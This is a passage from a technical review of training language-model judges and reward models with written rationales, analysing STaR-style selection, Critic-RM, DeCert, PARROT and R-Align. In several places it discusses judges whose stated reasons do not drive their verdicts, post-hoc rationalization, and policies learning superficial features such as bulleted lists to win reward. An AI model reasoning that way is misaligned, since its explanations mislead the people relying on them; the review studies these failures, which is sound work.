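Cosine similarity compares numerical representations of two texts and equals 1 when the texts are identical. The reported drift of about 0.75 to 0.81 implies similarities of −0.50 to −0.62, so the representations of the two explanations would point in roughly opposite directions. That is implausible for two short texts that reach the same verdict about the same summaries. The same measure gave a drift of 0.08 to 0.28 in the padding experiment. The larger figures may come from a different formula or an error, and they are poor evidence that the judges rewrote their reasons.

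Another measure was the share of explanations worded more like a description of the label-favoured side than like one of the other side. Mistral had the highest share, about 0.43, so even its explanations were more often closer to the other side. Three judges had shares of 0.10 or below.

Tapwal and colleagues acknowledge that they report no confidence intervals or repeated runs, studied only summaries, and didn't have people check the explanation measures. The gap between 76% and 8% is too large to be due to chance, but small differences between judges or prompts shouldn't carry much weight.

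### How the label returns through selection

Label-blind writing doesn't stay label-blind if developers use the preference label to decide which rationales to train on. The basic loop of STaR does this by keeping only the analyses whose verdicts match the label. The distribution of those analyses follows from Bayes' rule:

p(z | x, verdict = y) = p(z | x) · p(y | x, z) / p(y | x)

The left side is a distribution of rationales given the label. The writer never saw the label, but the collection as a whole depends on it. For the invented Mars judges, the share of analyses that mention the miscount changes as follows:

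| | Judge that uses its analysis | Judge that ignores its analysis |
|---|---|---|
| All analyses | 60% | 60% |
| Kept when the label says A | 88% | 60% |
| Kept when the label says B | 9% | 60% |

When the label is wrong, selection discards nearly every analysis in which the first judge noticed the error. The remaining analyses praise B's context and dates, and could pass for label-conditioned rationales. Selection doesn't filter the second judge's analyses this way, so 60% of those kept for B mention that B has the number wrong and then choose B anyway. Training on them would teach a model to give verdicts that don't follow from its reasons.

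Selection by label has an advantage over a hint because it can fail to produce a rationale, while a model with a hint will argue for nearly any label. If a judge picks A 99% of the time, at least one of eight analyses would agree with a wrong label only about 8% of the time, so developers would usually lose the pair instead of gaining a bad rationale. This protection disappears on harder pairs like the Mars one, where judges pick B 35% of the time and at least one of eight analyses would support the wrong label 97% of the time.

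#### Keeping single analyses

Mahan and colleagues used this kind of selection in two ways. First, they fine-tuned the model on analyses that reached the labelled verdict, which barely changed its accuracy on UltraFeedback (67.4%, against 67.75% for the untrained model). Second, they also used the analyses that reached the other verdict, as the rejected examples in Direct Preference Optimization, and accuracy rose to 73.9%.

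So the judge learned from the contrast between matching and non-matching analyses. That contrast also makes a wrong label more harmful, because training would push the judge away from the analyses that caught the Mars miscount. Con-J's false hints have the same effect, but here no prompt mentions a label.

Trivedi and colleagues applied a similar rule to scores. Their judge model wrote ten judgments per item, each a rationale followed by a score from 1 to 5. A judgment became the preferred example if its score matched the reference, and the rejected example if it missed by at least 2 points. They also tried selecting on the quality of the rationale, by having the judge rate its own judgments for accuracy and reasoning. That version scored 0.71 on RewardBench, compared with 0.75 for matching alone. They found that the model was poor at rating its own judgments and favoured those that gave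 high scores.

Human annotators preferred the final judge's rationales to those of the imitation-trained judge in 55% of cases, and to those of a judge fine-tuned on the best of several sampled outputs in 69%. Selecting on scores can therefore produce rationales that readers prefer, though 55% is only slightly more than half, and readers' preferences don't show whether a rationale led to its score.

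#### Keeping whole pairs

In *Self-Generated Critiques Boost Reward Modeling for Language Models*, Yu, Chen and colleagues (2025) apply the filter at a different point. In their system, Critic-RM, a model writes ten critiques of each response separately, each with a score from 1 to 10. The researchers average the scores for each response and keep a pair only if the labelled winner has the higher average. The model then refines the remaining critiques by summarising or ranking them, and the researchers train a reward model to write a critique, read it, and then score the response.

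Filtering on an average is safer than keeping any single analysis that agrees with the label. If the pipeline kept the Mars pair only when at least five of eight analyses supported the label, the wrong label would survive about 11% of the time, instead of 97%. Critiques written separately for each response also can't be tailored to a comparison the model hasn't made. But the filter still treats disagreement with the label as a sign of a bad critique. Yu and colleagues start from the hypothesis that good critiques align well with human preference labels, and when the label is wrong, the filter removes the good critiques along with the label.

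The better version of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model trained with this method scored 90.5% on RewardBench, against 86.4% for a standard reward model trained on the same pairs. Training on the unfiltered data gave worse results, especially on the benchmark's harder chat questions. The filter may help by removing poor critiques or by removing mislabelled pairs, but the experiment doesn't separate these two effects.

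Critiques can be used without selecting them by label. In *Improving Reward Models with Synthetic Critiques*, Ye, Greenlee-Scott and colleagues (2025) have a language model critique each response on its own, append the critique to the response, and train a scalar reward model on the result. They use the label to train the reward model but not to choose which critiques to keep. Critiques by GPT-4 Turbo raised accuracy on RewardBench's reasoning questions from 54.5% to 75.0% with a small base model, but lowered it from 90.3% to 87.1% with a model that had already been fine-tuned further. Unfiltered critiques are less influenced by the label than filtered ones, but the reward model doesn't have to use them.

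#### Grading the argument as well as the verdict

Sun and colleagues try to reward good reasons directly with a method called DeCert. It collects eight analyses from two models for each pair of responses and grades each analysis on whether its claims are true and follow from one another, whether it covers the issues that matter, and whether the claims support its verdict. Another model lists the issues that matter after reading the request and both responses, but without seeing the analyses or their verdicts.

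The grade for supporting the verdict assumes the worst case. Each criterion has a weight, and the claims that pass the checks place it somewhere between −1 (favours B) and 1 (favours A). A criterion that the analysis never discusses could lie anywhere in that range. Suppose accuracy has weight 0.7 and detail 0.3, and an analysis says only that B gives more detail. In the worst case, accuracy favours A completely, and the balance is 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 in favour of A. Because the analysis chose B, its support is −0.4, or a grade of 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. An analysis that chose A because of the miscount, while conceding that B gives more detail, would get 0.7. Selective praise like that in the label-conditioned Mars rationale gets a low grade, even though every statement in it is true.

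The preference label still comes first. DeCert combines the label and the quality grade as

total = (O + λQ) / (1 + λ)

where O is 1 if the verdict matches the label and 0 if it doesn't, Q is the overall quality grade from 0 to 1, and λ is a number between 0 and 1. With λ at 0.5, an analysis that chose the labelled winner for poor reasons (Q = 0.4) gets 0.8, and one that chose the other response for excellent reasons (Q = 0.9) gets 0.3. Sun and colleagues chose this rule deliberately, so that any correct verdict outranks any incorrect one. They also discard a pair if none of the eight analyses matches its label, which removes some bad labels and some pairs that were merely hard.

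Where all eight verdicts match the label, the ranking depends on quality alone. About 3,000 of the 8,000 training pairs came from such cases. Judges trained on the pairs were more accurate on RM-Bench than judges trained on verdicts alone, at 76.2% versus 73.5% for Qwen3-8B and 67.0% versus 63.3% for Llama-3.1-8B. On JudgeBench, where a judge has to be right in both response orders, the gains were 3.7 and 3.5 points. The verdict-only judges had no training pairs of this kind, so some of the improvement might come from extra data.

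Better agreement between an analysis and its verdict is useful, but training can produce it in two ways. The judge may learn to base its verdict on the analysis, or to write an analysis that suits the verdict it was already going to give. DeCert, like any method that looks only at the finished text, would score the two results the same. Telling them apart would require changing the analysis partway through and checking whether the verdict changes.

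## Training a label-blind model on label-conditioned rationales

Developers can have a teacher model that knows the preference label write rationales, then train a student model to write similar ones without seeing the label. The student gives its reasons before its verdict, as a label-blind judge does, but all its training examples come from a model that already knew which response won.

The clearest case is PARROT (Preference-Anchored Rationalization), which Wang and colleagues used to train RationalRewards, their reward model for generated and edited images. They compare the teacher to a human expert who forms a judgment and then puts the evidence for it into words.

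### The three phases of PARROT

Wang and colleagues started with about 80,000 preference pairs, 30,000 for image editing and 50,000 for images generated from text. Each pair has a user's instruction, two images and a human label, with no explanation.

In the first phase, the teacher, Qwen3-VL-32B-Instruct, an open model with 32 billion parameters, compares the two images. The prompt asks about four aspects: whether each image follows the instruction, whether an edited image keeps the parts that should stay the same, physical and visual quality, and the accuracy of any lettering. For each aspect, the teacher writes a justification, scores both images from 1 to 4, and fills in a "Winner" field with A, B or Tie. It ends with a summary. The hint is the line "Hint: human preference is:" followed by the label.

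In the second phase, the same teacher reads the rationale without the hint and picks the preferred image. Wang and colleagues keep the rationale only if its choice matches the label. About 72% pass, or 21,600 of the editing pairs and 36,000 of the others.

The student, an 8-billion-parameter model from the same family, then trains on the surviving rationales. Given the instruction and the images, it learns to write the rationale and the verdict.

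Wang and colleagues also need scores for single images, because an image generator in training produces images with nothing to compare them to. So the teacher scores each image separately. It is given the surviving comparison as a second hint, which the prompt forbids it to mention. This adds about 98,000 examples.

In the printed template for single images, each score comes before its justification. If the training examples kept that format, about 63% of them taught the student to score an aspect first and explain the score afterwards. This weakens Wang and colleagues' argument that RationalRewards is harder to exploit than a bare score because it has to reason before it scores. The model does reason first in the template for pairs, but the reward comes from the single-image scores. Even there, a score can still draw on what the student wrote about an earlier aspect.

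### What the evidence lower bound rewards

PARROT treats the rationale as a latent variable, something that influences the label but that nobody recorded. In principle, the student's probability for a label is a sum over every possible rationale:

P(y | x) = Σ_z P(z | x) · P(y | x, z)

Nobody can add up all possible texts, so Wang and colleagues maximize a quantity that can never exceed the logarithm of this sum, the evidence lower bound:

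log P(y | x) ≥ E_{z∼q}[ log P(y | x, z) ] − KL( q(z | x, y) ‖ P(z | x) )

Here q is the teacher's distribution of rationales, P is the student's, and E is an average over the teacher's rationales. The first term is high when the rationale and the pair together make the label likely. The second term subtracts the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which grows when the teacher writes rationales that the student would rarely write without the label. A rationale is good under this bound if it supports the label and a model without the label might have written it.

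The bound equals log P(y | x) when the teacher's distribution matches the Bayesian posterior, P(z | x, y). A developer would get the same distribution by sampling label-blind analyses from the student and keeping those whose verdicts match the label. *Variational Reasoning for Language Models* (2025), which uses the same kind of bound for reasoning problems, similarly describes the ideal distribution as the unaided reasoning distribution reweighted by each reasoning trace's chance of reaching a correct answer. In theory, then, showing the teacher the label produces samples from the same distribution as this filtering, with less computation.

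The invented Mars judge that uses its analysis can stand in for the student. As before, it picks B 5% of the time after an analysis that mentions the miscount and 80% of the time after any other, or 35% overall. Suppose the annotator has marked B. The table shows the bound, in bits, for three ways the teacher might respond to that label:

| Teacher told that B won | First term | Penalty | Bound |
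|---|---|---|---|
| Never mentions the miscount | −0.32 | 1.32 | −1.64 |
| Mentions it 9% of the time (the ideal) | −0.66 | 0.85 | −1.51 |
| Mentions it 60% of the time, as the student would | −2.72 | 0 | −2.72 |

The teacher that most openly discloses the miscount gets the lowest bound, and the ideal teacher omits the miscount 91% of the time. The bound measures how well the rationales account for the labels, so it doesn't protect against wrong labels.

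The bound doesn't favour reasons over bare verdicts either. Suppose a student writes only "Response B is better" 35% of the time and "Response A is better" the rest of the time, and a teacher told that B won writes "Response B is better". That sentence determines the label, so the first term is 0, and the penalty is log₂(1/0.35), or 1.51 bits. The bound is therefore −1.51, its maximum, although neither model has given a reason.

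#### A penalty that only the student feels

The penalty looks like a safeguard against rationales that nobody could write without the label. In PARROT it can't work that way, because Wang and colleagues never train the teacher. The divergence splits into two parts:

KL( q ‖ P ) = E_q[ log q(z | x, y) ] − E_q[ log P(z | x) ]

Only the second part of the divergence involves the student. With the teacher fixed, minimizing the divergence means making the teacher's rationales more probable under the student, which is ordinary supervised fine-tuning, as Wang and colleagues point out. A rationale that the student would never have written on its own stays in the training set, and its low probability gives it a larger loss than the other rationales.

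A student that imitated the teacher perfectly would defend each response as often as annotators chose it. If annotators marked B on 35% of pairs like the Mars one, the student would defend B on 35% of them, and the first phrase favoring either response would determine which one it defended. Such a student in effect guesses the label and then justifies the guess, although its output gives reasons before the verdict. Real students generalize across pairs and may do better, but the training loss doesn't reward them for it.

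### What the consistency check can catch

Wang and colleagues call the second phase a check on predictive consistency. In their formula, the teacher reads the rationale and the pair, including the images. But the printed prompt contains only the instruction and the rationale, and the accompanying text says the teacher must predict the preference from the rationale alone.

The check therefore tests whether a reader can tell from the text which image is supposed to have won, and a text can pass just by leaking the label. The paper doesn't describe removing the "Winner" fields. According to the paper, the prompt presents the rationale "in its entirety", with justifications, scores and summary. Removing the fields wouldn't help much, since a score of 3.5 for one image and 2.0 for the other gives the same information.

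The appendix lists three common faults in the rejected rationales, without saying how often each occurred:

- Some describe things that aren't in the images, such as a clear sunset in Image A when there is no sunset.
- Some ignore the hint and favour the other image, especially when the two are close in quality.
- Some are too vague to separate the images, such as a remark that both are of reasonable quality.

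A text-only check should catch the last two. It catches an imaginary sunset only when the sunset favours the losing image. If A is labelled the winner, praise for a sunset that isn't in A helps the rationale pass.

The filter may also favour one-sided rationales. The template has a winner for each aspect but no field for an overall winner, and the check accepts "Tie" as an answer. A careful comparison that gives two aspects to each image could easily be judged a tie and rejected, while one that prefers the winner on every aspect would pass. This might explain part of the 28% rejection rate, which is high for texts that name winners throughout. Students trained on the remaining rationales would then see few examples in which the better image has a real weakness.

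*Investigating the Impact of Rationales for LLMs on Natural Language Understanding* (2025) used a more direct version of the check. The model ended each rationale with its own judgment, and the researchers dropped the rationales whose judgment contradicted the label. They found that only about 50 in 10,000 rationales revealed that the model had been given the label, with phrases such as "aligns with the given label", and they rewrote these by hand.

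#### Wrong labels pass more easily than objections

A hypothetical dataset of 1,000 pairs, 200 of them mislabeled, shows what a text-only filter does to label noise. The teacher's rationale supports the label for 90% of the mislabeled pairs (180 rationales) and 98% of the correctly labeled ones (784). The other 36 rationales contradict their labels.

Filtering out rationales that disagree with their labels leaves 964 of 1,000. Of these, 180 defend a wrong label, which raises the share from 18% to 18.7%. Of the 36 rationales removed, 20 had correctly argued against a wrong label and 16 had argued for the worse response. The filter improves the match between text and label but removes few of the wrong labels.

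Real filters reject more than this one, but a retention rate of 72% doesn't show whether they reject the right rationales. If 20% of labels are wrong, a filter that kept 80% of the rationales for right labels and 40% of those for wrong labels would keep 72% overall, and about 11% of the rationales it kept would defend a wrong label. A filter that kept 67.5% of the rationales for right labels and 90% of those for wrong labels would also keep 72%, but 25% of the rationales it kept would defend a wrong label. The second case is quite possible if rationales for wrong labels are more one-sided because they have fewer true merits to weigh.

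#### When rereading the responses helps

A check could reread the responses instead of relying on the rationale. The next table compares three checks on the 964 rationales that agree with their labels. The first reads only the rationale. The second reads the rationale and both responses, but agrees with the rationale too often, keeping 95% of the sound rationales and 70% of the bad ones. The third judges the responses without seeing the rationale and is right 75% of the time, with errors independent of the annotator's. These rates are invented.

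| Check | Sound rationales kept | Kept for a wrong label | Wrong share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | 784 | 180 | 18.7% |
| Pair with rationale in view | 745 | 126 | 14.5% |
| Pair alone | 588 | 45 | 7.1% |

Judging the pair alone gives the cleanest data but discards 196 sound rationales to remove 135 bad ones. This could be worthwhile when a fifth of the labels are wrong. If only 2% were wrong, it would discard about 240 sound rationales to remove 14 bad ones, and a text-only check would be better. Discarding disagreements also removes the hard pairs first, which is the problem the hint was meant to solve.

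Rereading helps most when the fault is visible and the checker doesn't share the annotator's weakness. A checker that looked at the images could reject the imaginary sunset by verifying that one claim. Verifying claims wouldn't catch the Mars rationale, because everything it says about B is true. The checker would have to compare the responses itself and notice the count. If it also tended to prefer longer answers, it would make the same errors as the annotator, and the 7.1% would be far too optimistic. When the label records a matter of taste, there is no fault to find, so rereading only replaces the annotator's taste with the checker's.

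PARROT uses the teacher to check its own rationales, so even a version that used the images would share the teacher's blind spots. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the student inherits these blind spots, and suggest combining several teachers or having people correct the rationales.

### How much the student gained

RationalRewards matches human preferences well. The table gives its accuracy in percent on five sets of image pairs, three of edits and two of images generated from text:

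| Judge | MMRB2, generated | MMRB2, edited | EditReward-Bench, edited | GenAI-Bench, generated | GenAI-Bench, edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student before training | 59.4 | 61.7 | 51.9 | 55.1 | 50.1 |
| Student after plain distillation | 57.4 | 65.6 | 56.8 | 59.3 | 62.8 |
| RationalRewards | 64.2 | 70.3 | 66.2 | 69.8 | 80.1 |
| Teacher, without the hint | 64.1 | 67.3 | 64.2 | 66.9 | 76.3 |

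In plain distillation, the 8-billion-parameter model trains on the same volume of data from the same teacher, but without the hinted rationales. It trails RationalRewards by 6.8 points on the first benchmark and 17.3 on the last. Wang and colleagues conclude that the gains come from structured rationalization rather than access to a larger teacher.

The comparison supports the second half of that conclusion better than the first. RationalRewards beats its teacher on all five benchmarks. Two of those leads are tiny (one pair in a thousand on the first benchmark and about three pairs out of 133 on EditReward-Bench), but the 3.8-point lead on GenAI-Bench edits is harder to dismiss. A student that only copied the teacher's unaided judgment would be unlikely to beat the teacher this way, so RationalRewards probably learned something from the human labels.

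Plain distillation also lacked those labels. The two students therefore differ in whether their training used human preferences, as well as in whether it used hinted rationales and filtered data. The baseline also looks weak, since it scored 2 points below the untrained model on the first benchmark.

Three further runs would separate these effects. A student trained only on the verdicts for the same pairs would show what the labels contribute without any rationale. A second, trained on label-blind rationales that were kept when they matched the label, would show whether giving the writer the label works better than filtering by it. A third, trained on unfiltered label-conditioned rationales, would show what the filter adds. Wang and colleagues report none of these. Their closest comparison is with EditReward, a 7-billion-parameter model that outputs only a score. It scores 65.7 on GenAI-Bench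 edits, against 75.7 for a 7-billion-parameter version of RationalRewards. But EditReward was trained on different data, some 200,000 pairs, so the 10-point gap has several possible causes.

The paper's claim that its method needs 10 to 20 times less data also depends on the comparison. It holds against UnifiedReward, which used over a million pairs. Against EditReward the ratio is about 2.5, or just under 7 if only the paper's 30,000 editing pairs are counted. Wang and colleagues attribute some of the reduction to what the teacher already knew.

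RationalRewards also works better than the teacher as a reward for training generators. The image generator FLUX.1-dev scored 60.97 on a text-to-image benchmark before training, 66.53 after training with the teacher's scores, and 70.34 after training with those of RationalRewards. Training with a bare-score reward lowered its score to 60.12. The RationalRewards reward is the average of its aspect scores and doesn't use its written justifications. The result is therefore good evidence that the student's scores are useful, but it is weak evidence that its written reasons are true.

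### Reasoning without the answer

Training on hinted text creates a mismatch, because the student has to write without the answer that the teacher was given. *Coupled Variational Reinforcement Learning for Language Model General Reasoning* (2025) calls this mismatch fundamental when the hinted distribution serves as the teacher.

Peng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Post-Hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation*, measured it for ordinary questions. They gave a model a question with a finished answer, had it write reasoning that leads to the answer, and trained students on the result. One of their measures, trajectory anchoring, compares the model's uncertainty about each next word with and without the answer in view:

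anchoring = average over words of [ H(next word | question, text so far) − H(next word | question, answer, text so far) ]

H is entropy, so a high value means that the answer was steering the text throughout, even if the text never mentions it.

Telling the model not to reveal the answer until the end increased trajectory anchoring from 47.5 to 52.5, although overlap with the wording of the answer fell slightly, from 41.9 to 40.2 on the researchers' scale. Peng and colleagues suggest that a model has to keep track of an answer to avoid it. PARROT's single-image prompt contains a similar instruction, to act as if the assessment were the teacher's own judgment, which may have a similar effect.

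Students trained on 16,000 examples of reasoning written with the answer visible scored 44.0 on ArenaHard, a benchmark of open-ended requests. Students scored 45.2 when a strong model wrote the reasoning without seeing the answer, and 46.7 when they were trained on the best of three such attempts. On AIME 2025, a set of competition mathematics problems, an 8-billion-parameter model fell from 70.0 before training on answer-visible reasoning to 33.3 afterwards. That drop can't all be attributed to the hint, because Peng and colleagues say that their training data had no comparable mathematics, and they don't report an AIME score for students trained on reasoning written without the answer.

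Results improved when the teacher first drafted a skeleton of steps, such as "calculate the ratio", with the values left out, and then wrote the full reasoning from it. With a teacher trained to do this, the ArenaHard score rose to 55.1 and the AIME score to 44.2. For the Mars pair, the skeleton might read "compare the number of moons each response gives with the known number, then compare detail". A teacher told that B won could leave out the moon comparison, so the choice of steps can still reveal the label.

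The results may not transfer directly to preferences. In Peng and colleagues' work, the hidden answer is a full written response, so a student without it is missing a lot of information. A preference label is a single bit that the student can guess correctly more than half the time, but it determines which response nearly every sentence of the rationale supports.

Research on privileged information, the general term for anything only the teacher can see, is mixed on whether a hint as bare as a label helps. In *DOPD* (2026), a study of distillation, students did worse when the teacher was given only the final answer than when it was given no extra information, which the paper attributes to shortcut learning. High-level hints about the steps, without the worked details, helped most, with gains of up to 10.4 points. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), a review of a related method in which a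 model acts as its own teacher, reports that the same privileged information harmed models trained to think at length, by up to a relative 17%, but helped ordinary instruction-following models. If preference labels behave like final answers, a short description of what the annotator cared about would be a better hint than the name of the winner.

Training on rationales written from the correct label seems to make a student's reasons agree with its verdicts. In *Can MLLMs Reason About Visual Persuasion?*, a student trained this way was about 9 points more consistent than the same kind of model without that training, and about 7 points more consistent than one trained with reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct answers. The paper attributes this to the training data, in which every rationale fits its label. Such training could prevent the drift between reasons and verdicts that Ye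 and colleagues saw in Con-J. But a student that picked a side at the start and then argued for it would be just as consistent.

#### Training the teacher as well

The penalty in PARROT's bound could restrain the teacher if the teacher were also learning. Penaloza, Vattikonda and colleagues (2026), in *Privileged Information Distillation for Language Models*, train both at once, as one model with and without the extra information in its prompt. The teacher's objective is

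J_teacher = E[ R ] − β · KL( teacher ‖ student )

where R is the reward for completing the task and β sets the strength of the penalty. The teacher earns less for succeeding in ways that the student would be unlikely to try. In early experiments, training the teacher first and distilling it afterwards did worse. Their tasks involved agents that use tools to plan trips or serve customers, so the result is only a precedent for preference rationales.

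In the Mars example, suppose the teacher maximizes the first term of the bound minus a penalty of β times the divergence. When told that B won, the ideal teacher hides the miscount 91% of the time with β at 1, which is PARROT's bound, and 54% of the time with β at 5. As β grows further, the rate approaches the student's own 40%. A strong penalty limits the damage from a wrong label by weakening the influence of every label, including the correct ones that the student needs to learn from.

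## Using label-conditioned rationales to grade other judges

Developers also use label-conditioned rationales as answer keys. A judge explains its choice, and a second model checks whether the judge's reasons match a rationale written for the labelled winner. Checking only the verdict would miss judges that pick the right response for a poor reason.

*R-Align* (Lai, Huang et al., 2026) illustrates the problem with a user who froze during a presentation and feels terrible about it. Response A sympathizes and offers a bulleted list of ways to recover. Response B explains the role of the amygdala in public-speaking anxiety and tells the user to practise more. The judge correctly picks A, but because a bulleted list is easier to scan, whereas the reason given in the reference rationale is A's empathy. A policy trained on rewards from a judge like this could learn to write lists without learning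 to show empathy.

### Two judges with the same accuracy

Lai and colleagues noticed the problem when they compared two generative reward models, the specialized judge RRM-32B and the smaller, general-purpose Qwen3-14B. The two matched the labels about equally often on three preference datasets.

The researchers then used each judge to train a copy of Qwen3-8B, called the policy. The judge compared each of the policy's responses with one that a third model had written in advance. The policy earned +1 if the judge preferred its response and −1 if not, and it also got −1 if its response was much longer than the prepared one. Rewards rose steadily under both judges. The policy's scores on tests of science, code, instruction following and general conversation kept improving under Qwen3-14B but got worse under RRM-32B.

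To find out why, the researchers graded the judges' reasons. Let l be the labelled winner and l̂ the judge's verdict. A grading model sets v to 1 if the judge's reasons match the reference rationale and to 0 otherwise.

accuracy = (pairs with l̂ = l) / (all pairs)
spurious correctness = (pairs with l̂ = l and v = 0) / (pairs with l̂ = l)
fidelity score = (pairs with l̂ = l and v = 1) / (all pairs)

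The fidelity score therefore equals accuracy × (1 − spurious correctness). In percent, the two judges scored:

| Dataset | RRM-32B, accuracy | Qwen3-14B, accuracy | RRM-32B, spurious | Qwen3-14B, spurious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 74.7 | 74.1 | 59.0 | 40.0 |
| RewardBench 2 | 88.5 | 87.9 | 36.7 | 20.1 |
| PPE-Preference | 65.1 | 65.2 | 62.4 | 36.9 |

RRM-32B picks the labelled winner in 74.7% of HelpSteer3 pairs but gives matching reasons in only 30.6% of them. Qwen3-14B picks the winner in 74.1% of pairs and gives matching reasons in 44.5%.

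The grading model, Gemini 3 Pro, first extracts the decisive factors from the reference and then checks whether the judge named them. A rationale like "A is more detailed than B" fails if the decisive factor in the reference is something specific, such as a calculation error.

### Rewarding the verdict, or the verdict and the reasons

Lai and colleagues next trained Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B as judges under two reward rules. The outcome-only rule pays 1 for picking the labelled winner. Their own rule, R-Align, pays 1 only if the reasons also match the reference. On HelpSteer3, in percent:

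| Judge | Accuracy | Spurious correctness | Fidelity score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, before training | 74.1 | 40.0 | 44.5 |
| Qwen3-14B, outcome-only | 75.5 | 46.9 | 40.1 |
| Qwen3-14B, R-Align | 76.3 | 29.2 | 54.0 |
| Qwen3-8B, before training | 72.9 | 45.8 | 39.5 |
| Qwen3-8B, outcome-only | 72.9 | 44.6 | 40.4 |
| Qwen3-8B, R-Align | 73.1 | 34.6 | 47.8 |

Outcome-only training made the larger judge slightly more accurate but its reasons noticeably worse. The smaller judge showed no such trade-off on HelpSteer3, and its spurious correctness rose by only 1 to 2 points on the other two datasets, so it is doubtful that outcome-only training harmed it.

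Policies trained with the R-Align judges scored higher on average than those trained with outcome-only judges. The average over eight benchmarks rose from 53.9 before training to 57.6 with the smaller outcome-only judge and 59.7 with the smaller R-Align judge, and to 59.4 and 61.7 with the larger ones. Part of the advantage came from a smaller drop on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, where the policy fell from 67.6 to 58.3 with the smaller outcome-only judge but only to 64.2 with the smaller R-Align judge. On a test of instruction following, the smaller R-Align judge produced the worse policy, which scored 26.9 against 30.3 with the outcome-only judge.

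### Seven models behind the correlation

Lai and colleagues also report how well each measure of a judge predicts the average score of a policy trained with that judge. On HelpSteer3, the Pearson correlation is 0.947 for the fidelity score and 0.366 for accuracy.

Those figures come from seven judges, the six in the table above and RRM-32B. With so few points, the 95% interval around 0.947 runs from about 0.68 to 0.99, and the one around 0.366 from about −0.53 to 0.88. Even these intervals are too narrow, because six of the judges are versions of two models.

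RRM-32B also has a large influence on the result. Its accuracy is ordinary and its policy was the worst of the seven, which pulls the correlation for accuracy down. Leaving it out and recalculating from the published averages gives:

| Dataset | Accuracy, seven judges | Fidelity, seven judges | Accuracy, six judges | Fidelity, six judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 0.37 | 0.95 | 0.81 | 0.90 |
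| RewardBench 2 | 0.38 | 0.92 | 0.66 | 0.81 |
| PPE-Preference | 0.22 | 0.96 | 0.65 | 0.92 |

Fidelity is still the better predictor on all three datasets, but its lead nearly disappears on HelpSteer3. Leaving out RRM-32B makes sense because the researchers devised the measure to explain that judge's failure, and the same failure can't independently test it.

### Who wrote the answer key

RewardBench 2 and PPE-Preference contain labels but no reasons, so Lai and colleagues told Gemini 3 Pro which response had won and had it write the reference, which they call a golden judgment. They instructed the model to conclude in favour of the response labelled as the winner, rather than decide the winner itself. It was to list each response's strengths and weaknesses and highlight the traits that support the verdict. Where the responses don't differ materially, it was to "explain how minor factors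 (tone, brevity, formatting) justify the GT label", where GT means ground truth.

A golden judgment can therefore cite formatting, the kind of reason treated as a mistake in the presentation example, or justify a wrong label. For the Mars pair, the reference would probably praise Response B for its context and dates. A judge that picked A because B miscounts the moons would be marked wrong and get no credit for its correct reason. A judge that picked B and praised the context would get the highest fidelity score.

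For HelpSteer3, the references come from people. Gemini 3 Pro merged the comments of three annotators into one judgment, under instructions to treat their findings as fact and to side with the majority. The contrast between 59.0% and 40.0%, the rise to 46.9% and the correlation of 0.947 all use these references, so they don't depend on label-conditioned text. The training of the R-Align judges does depend on it, because three of the four data sources had only labels, and Lai and colleagues say that a model wrote the rationales for most of the training data.

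So Gemini 3 Pro wrote or merged every reference, graded every match, and also competed as a judge. It had the lowest spurious correctness, at 5.6% on HelpSteer3, 1.7% on RewardBench 2 and 1.6% on PPE-Preference. GPT-5 in its thinking mode was second on all three, at 11.7%, 3.4% and 6.9%. The PPE-Preference result is the most suspicious. Gemini 3 Pro matched only 62.7% of the labels there, fewer than RRM-32B, but when it agreed with a label, its reasons matched the reference 98.4% of the time. One would expect this if the same model wrote two explanations of the same verdict and then compared them.

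### What the circularity undermines

The circularity makes Gemini 3 Pro's lead hard to interpret. It also weakens a defence that Lai and colleagues offer. They concede that there can be several valid reasons for preferring one response in a pair, so a judge might fail for naming a good reason that the reference left out. They reply that strong models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro rarely fail, which suggests to them that the reasons behind good preference data are fairly objective. But strong models may explain things alike, so their agreement on why a response won is weak evidence of why the annotator preferred it.

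Sun and colleagues object more broadly that agreement with a reference explanation does not establish that a judge's reasons support its verdict. For this reason, their method grades each argument without a reference explanation. The objection would apply even to a reference written by the annotator.

Comparisons among the other judges are more reliable. RRM-32B does worse than Qwen3-14B on HelpSteer3, where people wrote the reasons, and by a similar or larger margin on the two datasets where Gemini 3 Pro wrote them. A bias toward Gemini's style of explanation could still favour one judge over the other, but to explain the gap on HelpSteer3, it would also have to affect scores based on human comments.

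The appendix to *R-Align* describes a check in which people decided whether Qwen3-14B's reasons matched the golden judgment on 53 HelpSteer3 pairs where it had picked the labelled winner. Measured against their decisions, Gemini 3 Pro's grades had an F1 score of 0.904 (F1 combines the share of its matches that were real with the share of real matches that it found). About 60% of Qwen3-14B's correct verdicts on HelpSteer3 come with matching reasons, so a grader that approved everything would score about 0.75. Gemini 3 Pro is clearly better than that, though 53 pairs is a small sample. The check did not assess whether the golden judgments were right, and the sample contained none of the label-conditioned ones.

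The policy results are the strongest argument for the references. Policies trained with R-Align judges did better on competition mathematics than those trained with outcome-only judges, and the correctness of those answers doesn't depend on Gemini 3 Pro's judgment. Training toward the references must therefore have taught the judges something useful. They may have learned the reasons behind the labels, or which features a much stronger model uses to compare two answers. Training a third judge on references that Gemini 3 Pro wrote without the label would help separate these explanations.

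HelpSteer3 also allows a cheaper test, which Lai and colleagues don't report. They could hide the annotators' comments, have Gemini 3 Pro write references from the labels alone, and measure how often those references include the same decisive factors as the merged human references. This would directly test how well label-conditioned rationales substitute for human ones.

### Human reasons as the answer key

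The Qwen team's *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, whose code is published as RationaleRM, avoids label-conditioned references. The researchers took 1,000 HelpSteer3 pairs, 250 each from code, science, general and multilingual requests, and had GPT-5 break the annotators' comments into separate, specific reasons. They discarded vague remarks and kept only pairs with three to seven reasons, 4.4 on average. They checked 93 of the results by hand and found them faithful to the comments.

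Each judge lists five reasons before its verdict. Another model then gives every combination of human reason i and judge's reason j a score s_ij, from 0 for no match to 1 for a complete one. The best one-to-one assignment π determines the total:

S = max over π of Σ s_ij, summed over the matched reasons (i, j) in π

rationale consistency = average over pairs of ( S / number of human reasons )

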